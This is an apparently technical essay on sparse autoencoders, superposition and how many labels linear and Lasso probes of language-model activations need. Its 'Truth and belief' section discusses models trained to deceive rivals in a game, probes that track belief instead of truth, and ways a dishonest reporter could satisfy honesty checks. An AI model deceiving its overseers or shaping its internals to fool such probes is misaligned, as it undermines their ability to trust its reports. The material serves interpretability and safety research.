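*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1, stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only one feature is on, the sign of h shows which. Applying the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to h gives f₁, and applying it to −h gives f₂, except when both features are on. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, this readout explains 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout explains only half, however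 rare the features are. A poor linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the feature, since the signal may be weak or the feature may need a nonlinear readout.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features each align with one neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees in the plane of those neurons makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular.

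SAEs try to recover such features. For each activation x, training repeats four steps.

1. The encoder computes one number per latent, Wx + e, where W is a matrix and e a vector of offsets.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves the latent values z. The original rule is a ReLU, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold learned for each latent.
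3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and z determines how much of each to add.
4. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖², and the ReLU version adds a multiple of the sum of the latent values. Gradient descent adjusts W, D and the offsets to reduce it.

The added penalty shrinks the active latents just as the Lasso shrinks large weights, which is one reason for the newer rules. The penalty encourages a sparse code, but this doesn't guarantee a sparse readout for any particular label.

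Wide SAEs are hard to train because latents can stop firing altogether. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents stopped firing in one line of work, and that a better training recipe reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. KSVD, a 20-year-old method, can also learn a dictionary. It alternates between assigning directions to activations and updating the directions. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab sped it up, and their version performed about as well as SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark.

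Dictionary learning needs no labels, so a researcher can learn the coordinates from millions of unlabelled activations and save the labels for fitting the probe. But the training loss depends only on reconstruction error and sparsity, so the latents need not match the concepts people want to probe.

### From 4,096 activations to a million latents

The next table shows how much harder the concept is to find with extra regressors if it still depends on the same number of them. It assumes independent latents with variance one, and the risks are for 512 labels with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, as before. The second column uses Wainwright's formula.

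| Regressors p | Labels for exact selection, k = 10 | Lasso excess risk, k = 10 | Lasso excess risk, k = 5 | Ridge excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 177 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 205 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 287 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Going from 4,096 activations to a million SAE latents multiplies the number of regressors, p, by 244. For a fixed k, this raises the label requirement by only about 60%, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of p. A modest fall in k offsets the increase. A concept that depends on six of the million latents needs about as many labels as one that depends on ten of the 4,096 activations. If a concept goes from 50 activations to five latents, the requirement falls from 882 labels to 144. However, k may not fall, since an SAE can also split one concept across several latents.

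The information an SAE loses can cancel the gain from sparsity. Suppose the best readout from the activations uses 50 coordinates and explains 80% of the variation in the labels. Suppose also that the best readout from the SAE's latents uses only 10 of 16,384 but explains 60%, because part of the concept is in what the SAE fails to reconstruct. With 512 labels, the Lasso's mean squared error on new labels is about 0.46 with the activations and 0.50 with the latents, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. If the latents explained 70%, their error would be 0.37, lower than with the activations.

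Rare latents are a further problem, because the Lasso can't learn anything about a latent that never fires in the labelled set. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's SAE, 408 of 16,384 latents are active per input, so an average latent fires on about 13 of 512 examples. With a million latents and the same number active, the average would be 0.2 examples. If all the latents were equally common, about four in five would never fire in the labelled set.

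A latent that fires only a few times is hardly more useful. If the labels are balanced and a latent fires only on positive examples, its measured effect is about √c noise standard deviations, where c is the number of examples on which it fires. The best threshold for k = 10 and p = 16,384 is about 2.8 standard deviations, so the latent must fire on at least eight examples to pass it. A curated dataset with many examples of the concept helps because the relevant latents fire more often than on ordinary text.

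### Representing a feature and reading it

A latent is a useful regressor only if we can work out its value from the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one. Let d be the number of activation dimensions, m the number of features, and q the number of active features per input.

- Under linear representation, the activation is a sum x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zⱼ is the value of feature j and aⱼ is its representation vector.
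- Under linear accessibility, each feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢᵀx is always within a small tolerance τ of zᵢ.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

bᵢᵀx = zᵢ(bᵢᵀaᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢᵀaⱼ).

The last sum is interference from the other active features. It is small if each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, even if those representation vectors overlap with one another. For the features in their example, "cat" and "happy", let the representation vectors be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If both features have the value 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Using cat's representation vector as the probe gives 1.6 instead of 1. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to happy's representation vector and gives exactly 1.

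A feature's probe vector and representation vector can be almost perpendicular, while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. Garg and colleagues show that this requires long vectors. If every vector has a length close to 1, each feature's two vectors are nearly the same.

The number of dimensions d that a layer needs for its features to be readable depends on the kind of readout. If the readout can be nonlinear, d of order q log(m/q) is enough. Such a readout finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduce the activation, which is the Lasso's idea applied to a single input. For linear probes, d of order q² log m is enough, and at least order (q²/log q) log(m/q) is necessary.

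If each of m features has a random direction in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions is at most about √(4 log m/d). The q features active on an input then produce at most q times that much interference, so about 4q² log m/τ² dimensions are enough to keep the total below τ.

The lower bound on the number of dimensions d comes from the m × m table of products bᵢᵀaⱼ. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, but its rank is at most d. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a table must have sizeable off-diagonal entries if d is too small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of features, then use a result from graph theory to find one probe with at least 2q interfering features. At least q of these push the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input with only q of those features active gives an error above τ.

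For a million features with 20 active per input, the formulas give these values.

| Readout | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | q log(m/q) | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (q²/log q) log(m/q) | 1,445 |
| Linear, sufficient | q² log m | 5,526 |

The formulas omit constants, so these values aren't estimates of the dimensions a real network needs. With τ = ½, the random construction needs 16 times the last value, or about 88,000 dimensions. The table does show that doubling q roughly doubles the first value and quadruples the last.

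Garg and colleagues also prove a similar lower bound for features that are either on or off and probes that only have to distinguish on from off. The bound still holds with an offset and a ReLU added to the linear probe, which is the form of a ReLU encoder in an SAE.

### Typical combinations of features

The requirement is quadratic because the probes must work on every combination of q features. If a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions each serve as their own probe, two directions typically overlap by about 1/64. The overlaps between a probe and 20 active features vary in sign and mostly cancel, so the interference is typically around √20/64, or 0.07. But for each probe, the 20 features with the largest positive overlaps contribute a total of about 1.4, more than the 1 contributed by the probe's own feature.

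Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for the typical case. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, all m readings are within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − η once

d ≥ (2q/τ²) log(2m/η),

leaving out measurement noise. For a million features, 20 active, τ = ½ and a 1% chance of failure, this gives 3,058 dimensions instead of 88,000. The dependence on q is now linear, as it is for nonlinear readouts.

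This is considerably less restrictive than the worst case, but some combinations still fail for any given set of directions, and unusual inputs may contain them. The theorem also assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, and Vompa describes the link to language models as speculative. For 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows about 34 active features, far fewer than the 408 in Tyagi and Heimersheim's SAE. The formula is conservative, though, because it covers cases where every active feature has full strength, while many active latents may be weak.

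### How many labels it takes to find the probe

These bounds show that someone who knows the representation vectors could construct good probe vectors. A prober has to estimate one from labeled examples, and the bounds don't give the number of labels needed to do that.

A rough calculation shows how different the two questions are. Suppose a concept matches one feature exactly, half the labelled examples have it, and the other q active features have random directions and full strength. The interference then forms a roughly Gaussian cloud around each class mean, and the earlier formula for the difference of class means gives the accuracy. For 4,096 dimensions:

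| Active features per input | 32 labels | 512 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 81% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 400 | 59% | 78% | 95% |

A dense probe needs very few labels when 20 features are active, even though the concept may be spread over all 4,096 activation coordinates. When 400 features are active, it does poorly even with 512 labels. By Wainwright's formula, a Lasso on the true feature values would need only about 30 labels to pick this feature out of a million, no matter how many are active. Sparse coordinates therefore help most when many features are active at once. But that is also when an SAE computes its latents least accurately, because its encoder is subject to the same interference as a linear probe.

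These figures depend on the balanced labels, which give the feature's direction high variance. For ordinary inputs, a bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the best linear readouts of m uncorrelated, equal-variance features in d dimensions explain on average at most d/m of each feature's variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.4%. A probe trained on unselected examples therefore has only a weak signal to learn from, even if the network stores the concept as a single clean feature.

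## When does a probe predict well and still find the wrong direction?

A probe can predict well with the wrong weights when its regressors are correlated, because an error in one weight can cancel an error in another. Activations and SAE latents are correlated, so an accurate probe can still misidentify the direction or latents that represent a concept.

### Two nearly identical latents

Suppose two latents have variance one and a correlation of 0.99, and the label depends only on the first, so β = (1, 0). A probe with weights b has an excess risk of (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents. An error that raises both weights by the same amount adds about 200 times as much excess risk as an error that raises one weight and lowers the other by that amount.

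| Weights | Excess risk | Cosine with β | Excess risk if the latents become independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |

With plenty of labels and λ = 0.1, ridge splits the weight between the two latents, giving (0.52, 0.43). As the Lasso's penalty decreases from a high value, the latent with the larger correlation with the labels in that sample enters first. With 32 labels and σ² = 0.25, this is the wrong latent about one time in five. Either way, the probe predicts well until the correlation between the latents changes, and then a probe on the wrong latent can do worse than always predicting zero.

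More labels do solve this problem. With 512, the wrong latent enters first in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

If the true weights are spread over a correlated group, the Lasso is wrong to choose one member, even when it predicts best. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, reran a well-known example with six regressors in two groups of three, each group made up of noisy copies of one hidden variable. The elastic net came much closer to the true weights, but the Lasso predicted new data better.

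### The irrepresentable condition

With more than two regressors, the Lasso can select a wrong one no matter how many labels there are. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition that decides this. Write Σ₁₁ for the covariance of the relevant regressors with one another, Σ₂₁ for the covariance of the irrelevant ones with the relevant ones, and s for the signs of the relevant weights. The irrepresentable condition is that every entry of

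|Σ₂₁Σ₁₁⁻¹s|

is below 1. To check it, regress each irrelevant column on the relevant ones, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that column's weight in β, and add them up. For a fixed set of regressors and a growing number of labels, the condition is sufficient for selecting the right regressors with the right signs, and necessary apart from a borderline case.

Zhao and Yu's example has independent x₁ and x₂ with variance one, and an irrelevant third regressor

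x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is independent noise. If β = (2, 3, 0), the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 and the condition fails. If β = (−2, 3, 0), the sum is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and it holds.

In the failing case, the covariances of the three regressors with the label are 2, 3 and 3.33, so the Lasso adds x₃ first. It never drops x₃, because shrinkage leaves equal amounts of x₁ and x₂ unexplained, and x₃'s covariance with the residual includes two thirds of each amount. With unlimited labels and a penalty of 0.1 (squared error divided by 2n), the Lasso's weights are (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). Their excess risk is only 0.03, against 13 for always predicting zero, and their cosine with β is above 0.99. The Lasso therefore predicts well and nearly recovers the direction of β, but it wrongly includes x₃.

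SAE latents could easily produce this pattern. Suppose the label is "this text is not in English" and the two relevant latents are one that fires on French and one that fires on German. A third latent fires on accented letters. Both relevant weights are positive and the third latent correlates with both relevant latents, so the Lasso may select the third latent at any sample size.

The condition is hard to guarantee in advance. It holds if all correlations are below 1/(2k − 1), but for k = 10 that limit is 0.053, and with 512 labels even correlations between independent columns often exceed it by chance. Zhao and Yu also drew random covariance matrices for 256 regressors. The condition held for 19.5% of the matrices when an eighth of the regressors were relevant, and for none of 1,000 when a quarter were. Real latents don't follow that distribution, so the percentages only show how quickly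 the condition becomes harder to meet as k grows.

### When hidden factors drive everything

A sparse probe can predict well even when the true readout is completely dense. Bratsberg and colleagues study a model in which m hidden factors f drive both the label and all p regressors:

y = θᵀf + ε, and x = Aᵀf + e.

If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, the best linear readout of the label is β = (AᵀA + Ψ)⁻¹Aᵀθ, where Ψ is the covariance of the noise e. This readout usually has non-zero weights on all of the regressors or on a fixed share of them.

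With one factor, θ = 1, and 4,096 regressors that each equal the factor plus independent noise of variance one, every entry of β is 1/4,097. A probe that uses any 20 of the regressors, each with a weight of 1/21, has an excess risk of 0.047, because averaging 20 noisy copies gives a good estimate of the factor. But the probe's cosine with β is 0.07.

The Lasso works here because the sum of absolute weights stays small even though k is enormous (in the example it is just under 1). Bratsberg and colleagues prove that this sum stays bounded as p grows, provided that the noise variances stay within fixed limits and the factors reach a constant share of the regressors. For p at least n and a suitable penalty, they then bound the prediction error on the training inputs by

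(21/2n) · [Cσ²(√(m + c₀/p)/(√2 − 1) + t)]^(4/3) · ‖β‖₁^(2/3),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−t²). C and c₀ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so the formula gives trends rather than numbers. The bound rises with the number of factors and falls as p grows, because extra regressors carry more information about the same factors.

Their simulations used three factors, 100 examples and between 5 and 10,000 regressors, with each factor influencing a fifth of the regressors. They tried four kinds of noise, two of them correlated across regressors. Once there were more regressors than examples, adding regressors lowered the Lasso's relative prediction error but increased the error in its weights. By 10,000 regressors, the type of noise made little difference.

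A probe that predicts well from twenty neurons is therefore weak evidence that the concept depends on those neurons. A more informative test is to remove those neurons, refit on the rest and see whether accuracy falls. In the one-factor example, accuracy would barely change.

### Scaling the latents

Two theory papers from 2024 show that the Lasso can also fail when the labels depend on only a few regressors, because it applies the same penalty to regressors on very different scales.

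Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, consider regressors whose weighted sums can have an average square as low as 1/B when the squared weights sum to one. With n at least p, the best achievable squared error in β for k non-zero weights is of order σ²Bk log(ep/k)/n. Soft-thresholding the ordinary least-squares weights achieves this, but the Lasso doesn't. With n = p, B = √n and a single non-zero weight, the best achievable error goes to zero as n grows, while the Lasso's worst-case error stays above a positive constant even if someone who knows β picks the penalty.

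The columns in their counterexample are uncorrelated, and half of them have a larger variance than the rest. A Lasso penalty large enough to exclude noise from the high-variance columns sets a far higher threshold, in noise standard deviations, for the low-variance ones. The same happens with SAE latents, because rare latents have much lower variance. A penalty that sets the threshold at 3 noise standard deviations for a 0–1 latent that fires on half the inputs sets it at about 47 for one that fires on one input in a thousand. Rescaling every latent to variance one removes this bias if the latents are uncorrelated.

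Scaling each latent to unit variance can be the wrong choice when latents are correlated. *Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a few hidden variables (the "latents" of the title, not SAE latents) make the regressors correlated, and that the label depends on only k of the regressors. For example, one SAE latent might fire on deception of any kind and another on deception in fiction, with a correlation of 0.99. The label "deception outside fiction" then depends on the difference between them. To give that difference a variance of one, the weights must be about 7.1 and −7.1, so the Lasso's penalty is 14 times what it would be for a label that matches one latent.

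Kelner and colleagues' remedy is to lower the penalty on regressors that the others nearly determine. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Start with each regressor scaled to variance one.
2. For each regressor, measure how much of its variance remains after subtracting the best combination of the others, with a limit on the sum of absolute weights.
3. If too little remains for some regressor, halve the squared scale used for its penalty and check again.

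The rescaled Lasso needs on the order of (k² + h) log p labels, where h is the number of hidden variables, while the ordinary Lasso can need a number proportional to p. For k = 10, h = 20 and p = 16,384, the first formula gives about 1,200 labels, ignoring constants. Exhaustive search needs only about k log p, or 97. However, Kelner and colleagues give evidence, based on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials, that no efficient algorithm can avoid the k² term in general.

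The rescaling uses no labels, so a prober could compute it from unlabelled activations. It seems worth trying on correlated latents, although the guarantee assumes Gaussian regressors, and SAE latents aren't Gaussian because they are zero on most inputs.

### Truth and belief

Some ambiguities remain however many labels we collect. In the vault example from eliciting latent knowledge, "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person watching the video would believe that the diamond is in the vault" are either both true or both false in every scene people can label. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that answers according to the first statement the direct translator, and one that answers according to the second the human simulator.

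Suppose both answers are linear readouts of the activations, with weights β_T for truth and β_B for belief. The expected squared error of a probe b on the training distribution is

R(b) = σ² + (b − β_T)ᵀΣ(b − β_T).

If the answers agree on every training input, then xᵀβ_T = xᵀβ_B for all of them, so the activations have no variance along β_T − β_B and R(β_B) = R(β_T) = σ². For the two nearly identical latents, the activations had a small variance along the corresponding direction, and enough labels could separate them. Here the variance is zero, so more labels of the same kind don't help choose between β_T and β_B.

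Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If tampering fools the labellers in a few training scenes, β_B fits the labels better than β_T, and adding labels makes the probe more likely to find β_B.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* produced this ambiguity in a controlled game. A model sees a secret bit and should report it to an ally but report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to either label gives the same probe. On rival trials, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to one.

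In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded, and the first probe's low score isn't evidence that the model had stopped representing it. The mixed probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The labels alone therefore don't determine what a probe tracks.

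### Would a preference for sparsity pick the truth?

Among weight vectors that fit equally well, the Lasso selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Whether that vector is the right direction depends on how the network represents each answer.

In the earlier example with one feature per position, reading the truth takes 4,000 weights of 1. If the same layer has a single 0–1 feature for "the camera shows the diamond", reading the appearance takes only one weight of 1, so the Lasso picks the appearance. If a later layer had a single feature for the truth, and a person's belief depended on thirty visual cues, the Lasso would probably pick the truth. If each answer has a single feature on the same scale, their penalties are equal. Ridge then splits the weight equally between them and gives a score halfway between yes and no on the tampered scenes, where the two answers differ.

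Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about penalising the complexity of the whole reporter. Such a penalty might favour honesty, since a human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to locate a few concepts. Their counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics. The translation becomes more complex with each layer of abstraction between the predictor's model and the human one, while the human model stays the same size, so the translator can end up more complex than the simulator. This argument is about possible networks and doesn't establish how often real ones are like that.

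The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, but this preference has a similar problem. A dishonest reporter could satisfy it by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

Specifying which concept to ignore breaks the tie more directly. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the influence of an unwanted concept's direction on a model's output. In a bird-classification dataset where the background matched the label on every training image, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to its ceiling. Doing the same for truth would require a separate direction for what people believe.

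There is weak evidence that such a direction exists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate false statements that people of a past era believed from false statements they didn't, and the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The evidence is weak because noisy probes for the same concept can also be nearly perpendicular. In the earlier ridge example, two probes trained on separate sets of 512 labels had a cosine of only about 0.10.

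### Covering more kinds of example

When people can label examples that separate the candidates, the variety of the labels matters more than their number. Checkervarty measured this in October 2026 for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The tests covered 14 kinds of conversation, four to six per concept. The main probes used activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT and were trained on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations.

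To compare learning curves, Checkervarty defines the half-gain size as the number of examples that gives half of a probe's eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. When a probe trained only on the kind of conversation it would face, the median was 7 to 11 synthetic examples for all three concepts, so the higher number for instruction following didn't come from each kind of example being hard to learn.

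The concepts differed in how much one kind of example helped with the others. The table gives medians for synthetic examples, with medians for real examples in parentheses.

| Concept | Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind | Share of the gain from other kinds alone | AUROC on kinds not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | about 1 (1.5) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Harmful reply | about 2 (2.5) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
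| Follows instruction | about 5 (4.7) | two thirds (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

This lack of transfer explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other concepts on synthetic examples, and 66% on real ones. Within each kind of conversation, activations have almost no variance along some directions. More conversations of that kind can't determine the regression weights along those directions, but a different kind might.

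Checkervarty also gives a budgeting rule. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, the rule multiplies the half-gain size for one kind by about 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T). For instruction following, this multiplier is 3, while the measured value is about 5. The rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 synthetic ones, which is accurate enough to rank concepts but not to plan an exact budget. The ranking is based on only three concepts.

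Each kind of conversation has its own difference between class means, and these differences were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts. High-stakes probes still transferred almost perfectly from one kind of conversation to another, so a low cosine between two probes doesn't show that they will disagree on new data.

### Checks on a recovered direction

One way to check a probe's direction is to fit the probe on two halves of the data that share no examples or templates, then compare the two directions. A low cosine means that noise or near-duplicates largely determine the weights. For the Lasso, it also helps to count how often each latent is selected over many random halves. Grouping highly correlated latents first keeps two interchangeable latents from splitting the count and both looking unreliable. High stability rules out noise but not an ambiguity shared by both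 halves, because if the labels fit belief as well as the intended concept, the probe can find belief each time.

Refitting a probe can also create differences that aren't in the network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted on ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs for truth from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on a separate prompt and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Anyone comparing prompts or checkpoints should report results from both refitted and frozen probes, because a frozen probe can also fail if the task changes.

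**Contrast sets** are examples on which the candidate labels disagree. A prober needs several kinds, because contrast examples also differ from ordinary ones in other ways. If truth and appearance were the only two candidates, one correctly labelled tampered scene would nearly be enough to tell them apart. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies pair one prompt with a harmful and a harmless answer, so a probe that only detects the topic does no better than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* trains a probe on simple facts plus answers that conflict with the instructions, and tests it on models that play characters with false beliefs. The model answers the test questions correctly and consistently as an ordinary assistant, which gives an independent record of the model's knowledge.

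Contrast sets are hardest to build for the cases most important to ELK, because nobody can label tampering that no person can detect. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing nearly identical scenes where the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a person. This comparison works as a test, but a reporter trained on it could learn to look consistent without being honest.

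**Causal intervention.** Adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, tests whether the direction affects the model's output. The probe's weight vector is often not the best direction for this test. Suppose a concept moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and in both classes the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between coordinates. The best weights for classification are proportional to (1, −0.9), because the second coordinate helps cancel the noise in the first. They classify 98.9% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for the difference of class means, but they point 42 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

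In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) inserted concepts such as a timestamp into pictures, so they knew the true change in the image classifiers' activations. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and three datasets, the weights of a linear classifier separated the classes better, but the difference of means aligned better with the true change.

The deception game gave a similar result. At layer 32 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B, adding varying amounts of the mixed-fit direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals only between 0.37 and 0.52 when the secret bit was 1. The ally-fit direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93, even though it was much worse at detecting truth on those trials. A direction that changes the output may control the answer rather than represent the truth, and a probe whose direction has little effect may still detect the right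 thing.

An easier check is to divide the squared distance between class means by the total variance within the classes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports that in simulations with many overlapping features, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means matched the true direction. Across six language models and 38 datasets, its correlation with steering success was 0.76. A low ratio can be a sign that noise has obscured the direction. But the ratio can't distinguish truth from belief when the two labels agree on every example, because both then have the same class means and the same ratio.

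## Are concepts and computations inside language models sparse?

In the running example, the Lasso does much better than ridge only if a concept depends on about 50 coordinates or fewer. Most of the evidence on whether real concepts are that sparse comes from probes restricted to a few neurons or SAE latents.

### Reading an accuracy curve

We can train a probe that may use only one unit (a neuron or a latent), then two, then four and so on, and plot its accuracy on held-out examples. If a probe with k units is as accurate as an unrestricted probe, k units are enough to predict the label. The shape of the curve also gives some idea of how the network stores the concept. The table gives three invented examples with balanced labels.

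| How the network stores the concept | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit fires on 95% of positive examples and on no negative ones | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Positive examples come in 20 equally common kinds, each with its own unit | 52.5% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Every unit is a noisy copy of the concept, with independent noise and class means one standard deviation apart | 69% | 84% | 98% | almost 100% |

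As the earlier one-factor example showed, a curve that flattens after k units doesn't prove that the true readout has only k non-zero weights. The curve can also overstate k, because many studies rank units by the difference between their class means. The top five units may then be near-copies of one another, while a more useful unit ranks sixth.

### Neurons and residual-stream axes

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues drew such curves for more than 100 features of text, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed neurons in the feed-forward layers. Starting from 256 neurons, they repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights and refitted the probe, until one neuron was left. For small k, they also ran an algorithm that finds the provably best set of k neurons.

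A single neuron was enough to detect some features. In the middle layers, some neurons fired almost only on French text, and others almost only on code written in Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. A neuron can therefore identify French text very well without the model depending on it much.

In early layers, by contrast, many single neurons could separate a two-word term such as "social security" from other pairs containing one of its words. But on ordinary text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations, because the three neurons shared few other triggers.

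A curve that starts low and ends high doesn't establish superposition, though. "Is an athlete" might be stored in overlapping neurons or as the union of separate neurons for each sport. We can tell these apart by checking whether the neurons fire together or one at a time. This check doesn't work for a combination such as "living female soccer player", which a network could compute from three neurons that each represent one concept and all fire at once.

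Larger models had sparser representations on average, but parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for capitalised text with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Detecting capitalised text in general would then take more neurons. All seven models are small by current standards and the trends are mixed, so I wouldn't extrapolate to frontier models.

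The residual stream's axes have no special role in the computation, but they still seem to be informative about some concepts. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked only at whether each coordinate is positive or negative. For each of 175 categories, such as animals and emotions, they ran 50 example words one at a time through four models. They looked for axes on which the examples mostly had one sign and the rest of the vocabulary mostly had the other. The best axis for each category had an average balanced accuracy of 85% to 88%, compared with about 65% for random sets of words.

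An algorithm also grouped related words without labels. The median group had a characteristic sign pattern on 44 to 181 residual-stream axes, depending on the model. In Mistral 7B it was 92 of 4,096, or about 2%. If those were the non-zero weights in the running example, the Lasso would do modestly better than ridge. But the count depends on how consistent a sign has to be, and it measures how each axis relates to the concept on its own, which isn't the same as a regression weight. The words were also processed without surrounding text. In running text, about 42% of the coordinates changed sign, mostly those with small values.

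### SAE latents

Probes limited to one or a few inputs work better on SAE latents than on residual-stream axes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and tested each with probes on one, two or five latents. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the probes on SAE latents all clearly beat probes on the same number of residual-stream axes, which got about 65% of examples right.

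Most concepts are not single latents, however. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on a broader set of 113 tasks for SAEs trained on activations from the same layer, rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. One of these SAEs reached an average accuracy of 76.5% with one latent and 81.0% with five. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that these 113 tasks give a less noisy score than the handful in the original benchmark because there are more of them and because the probe is a logistic regression with the Lasso's penalty, tuned by cross-validation.

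In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) extended the curves to 32 latents. Their new type of SAE beat standard ones at the same number of latents on 36 tasks, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. They also made concepts sparser without a dictionary. They ranked the 2,304 directions in layer 12 or 20 by their average effect on the model's final layer and deleted all but the top 1,536. This made probes restricted to a few residual-stream axes more accurate on the 36 tasks. On the 113 tasks, it made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

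An SAE with more active latents per token can allow a probe that uses fewer of them. Noroozi and colleagues trained SAEs with 40, 80, 160 or 320 active latents per token, and the version with 320 was always the best for probing on the 113 tasks. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the best single-latent probes came from wide SAEs with more than 200 active latents, above the range that researchers usually consider most interpretable. It is therefore better to choose a dictionary for the Lasso by comparing probes trained on each candidate than by picking the one with the fewest active latents.

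A single latent can also score well by chance, because some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core parts of SAEs at their random starting values, and the best single latents still predicted concepts about as well as those of fully trained SAEs.

In a large dictionary, some latent may separate two classes well by chance. Suppose the gap between the classes accounts for 10% of the total variance of the activations, and the rest is Gaussian and spread over many directions. By a rough calculation, the best of 16,384 random directions then classifies about 91% of examples correctly. If the gap accounts for only 1% of the variance, accuracy falls to 66%. A good single-latent probe is therefore evidence of a meaningful sparse readout only if it beats the best latent of a random dictionary of the same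 size.

Results on images agree with those on text. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched human-labelled attributes to SAE latents for the image model CLIP. Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did, and every SAE performed well below a linear probe on the original embeddings.

### Splitting and absorption

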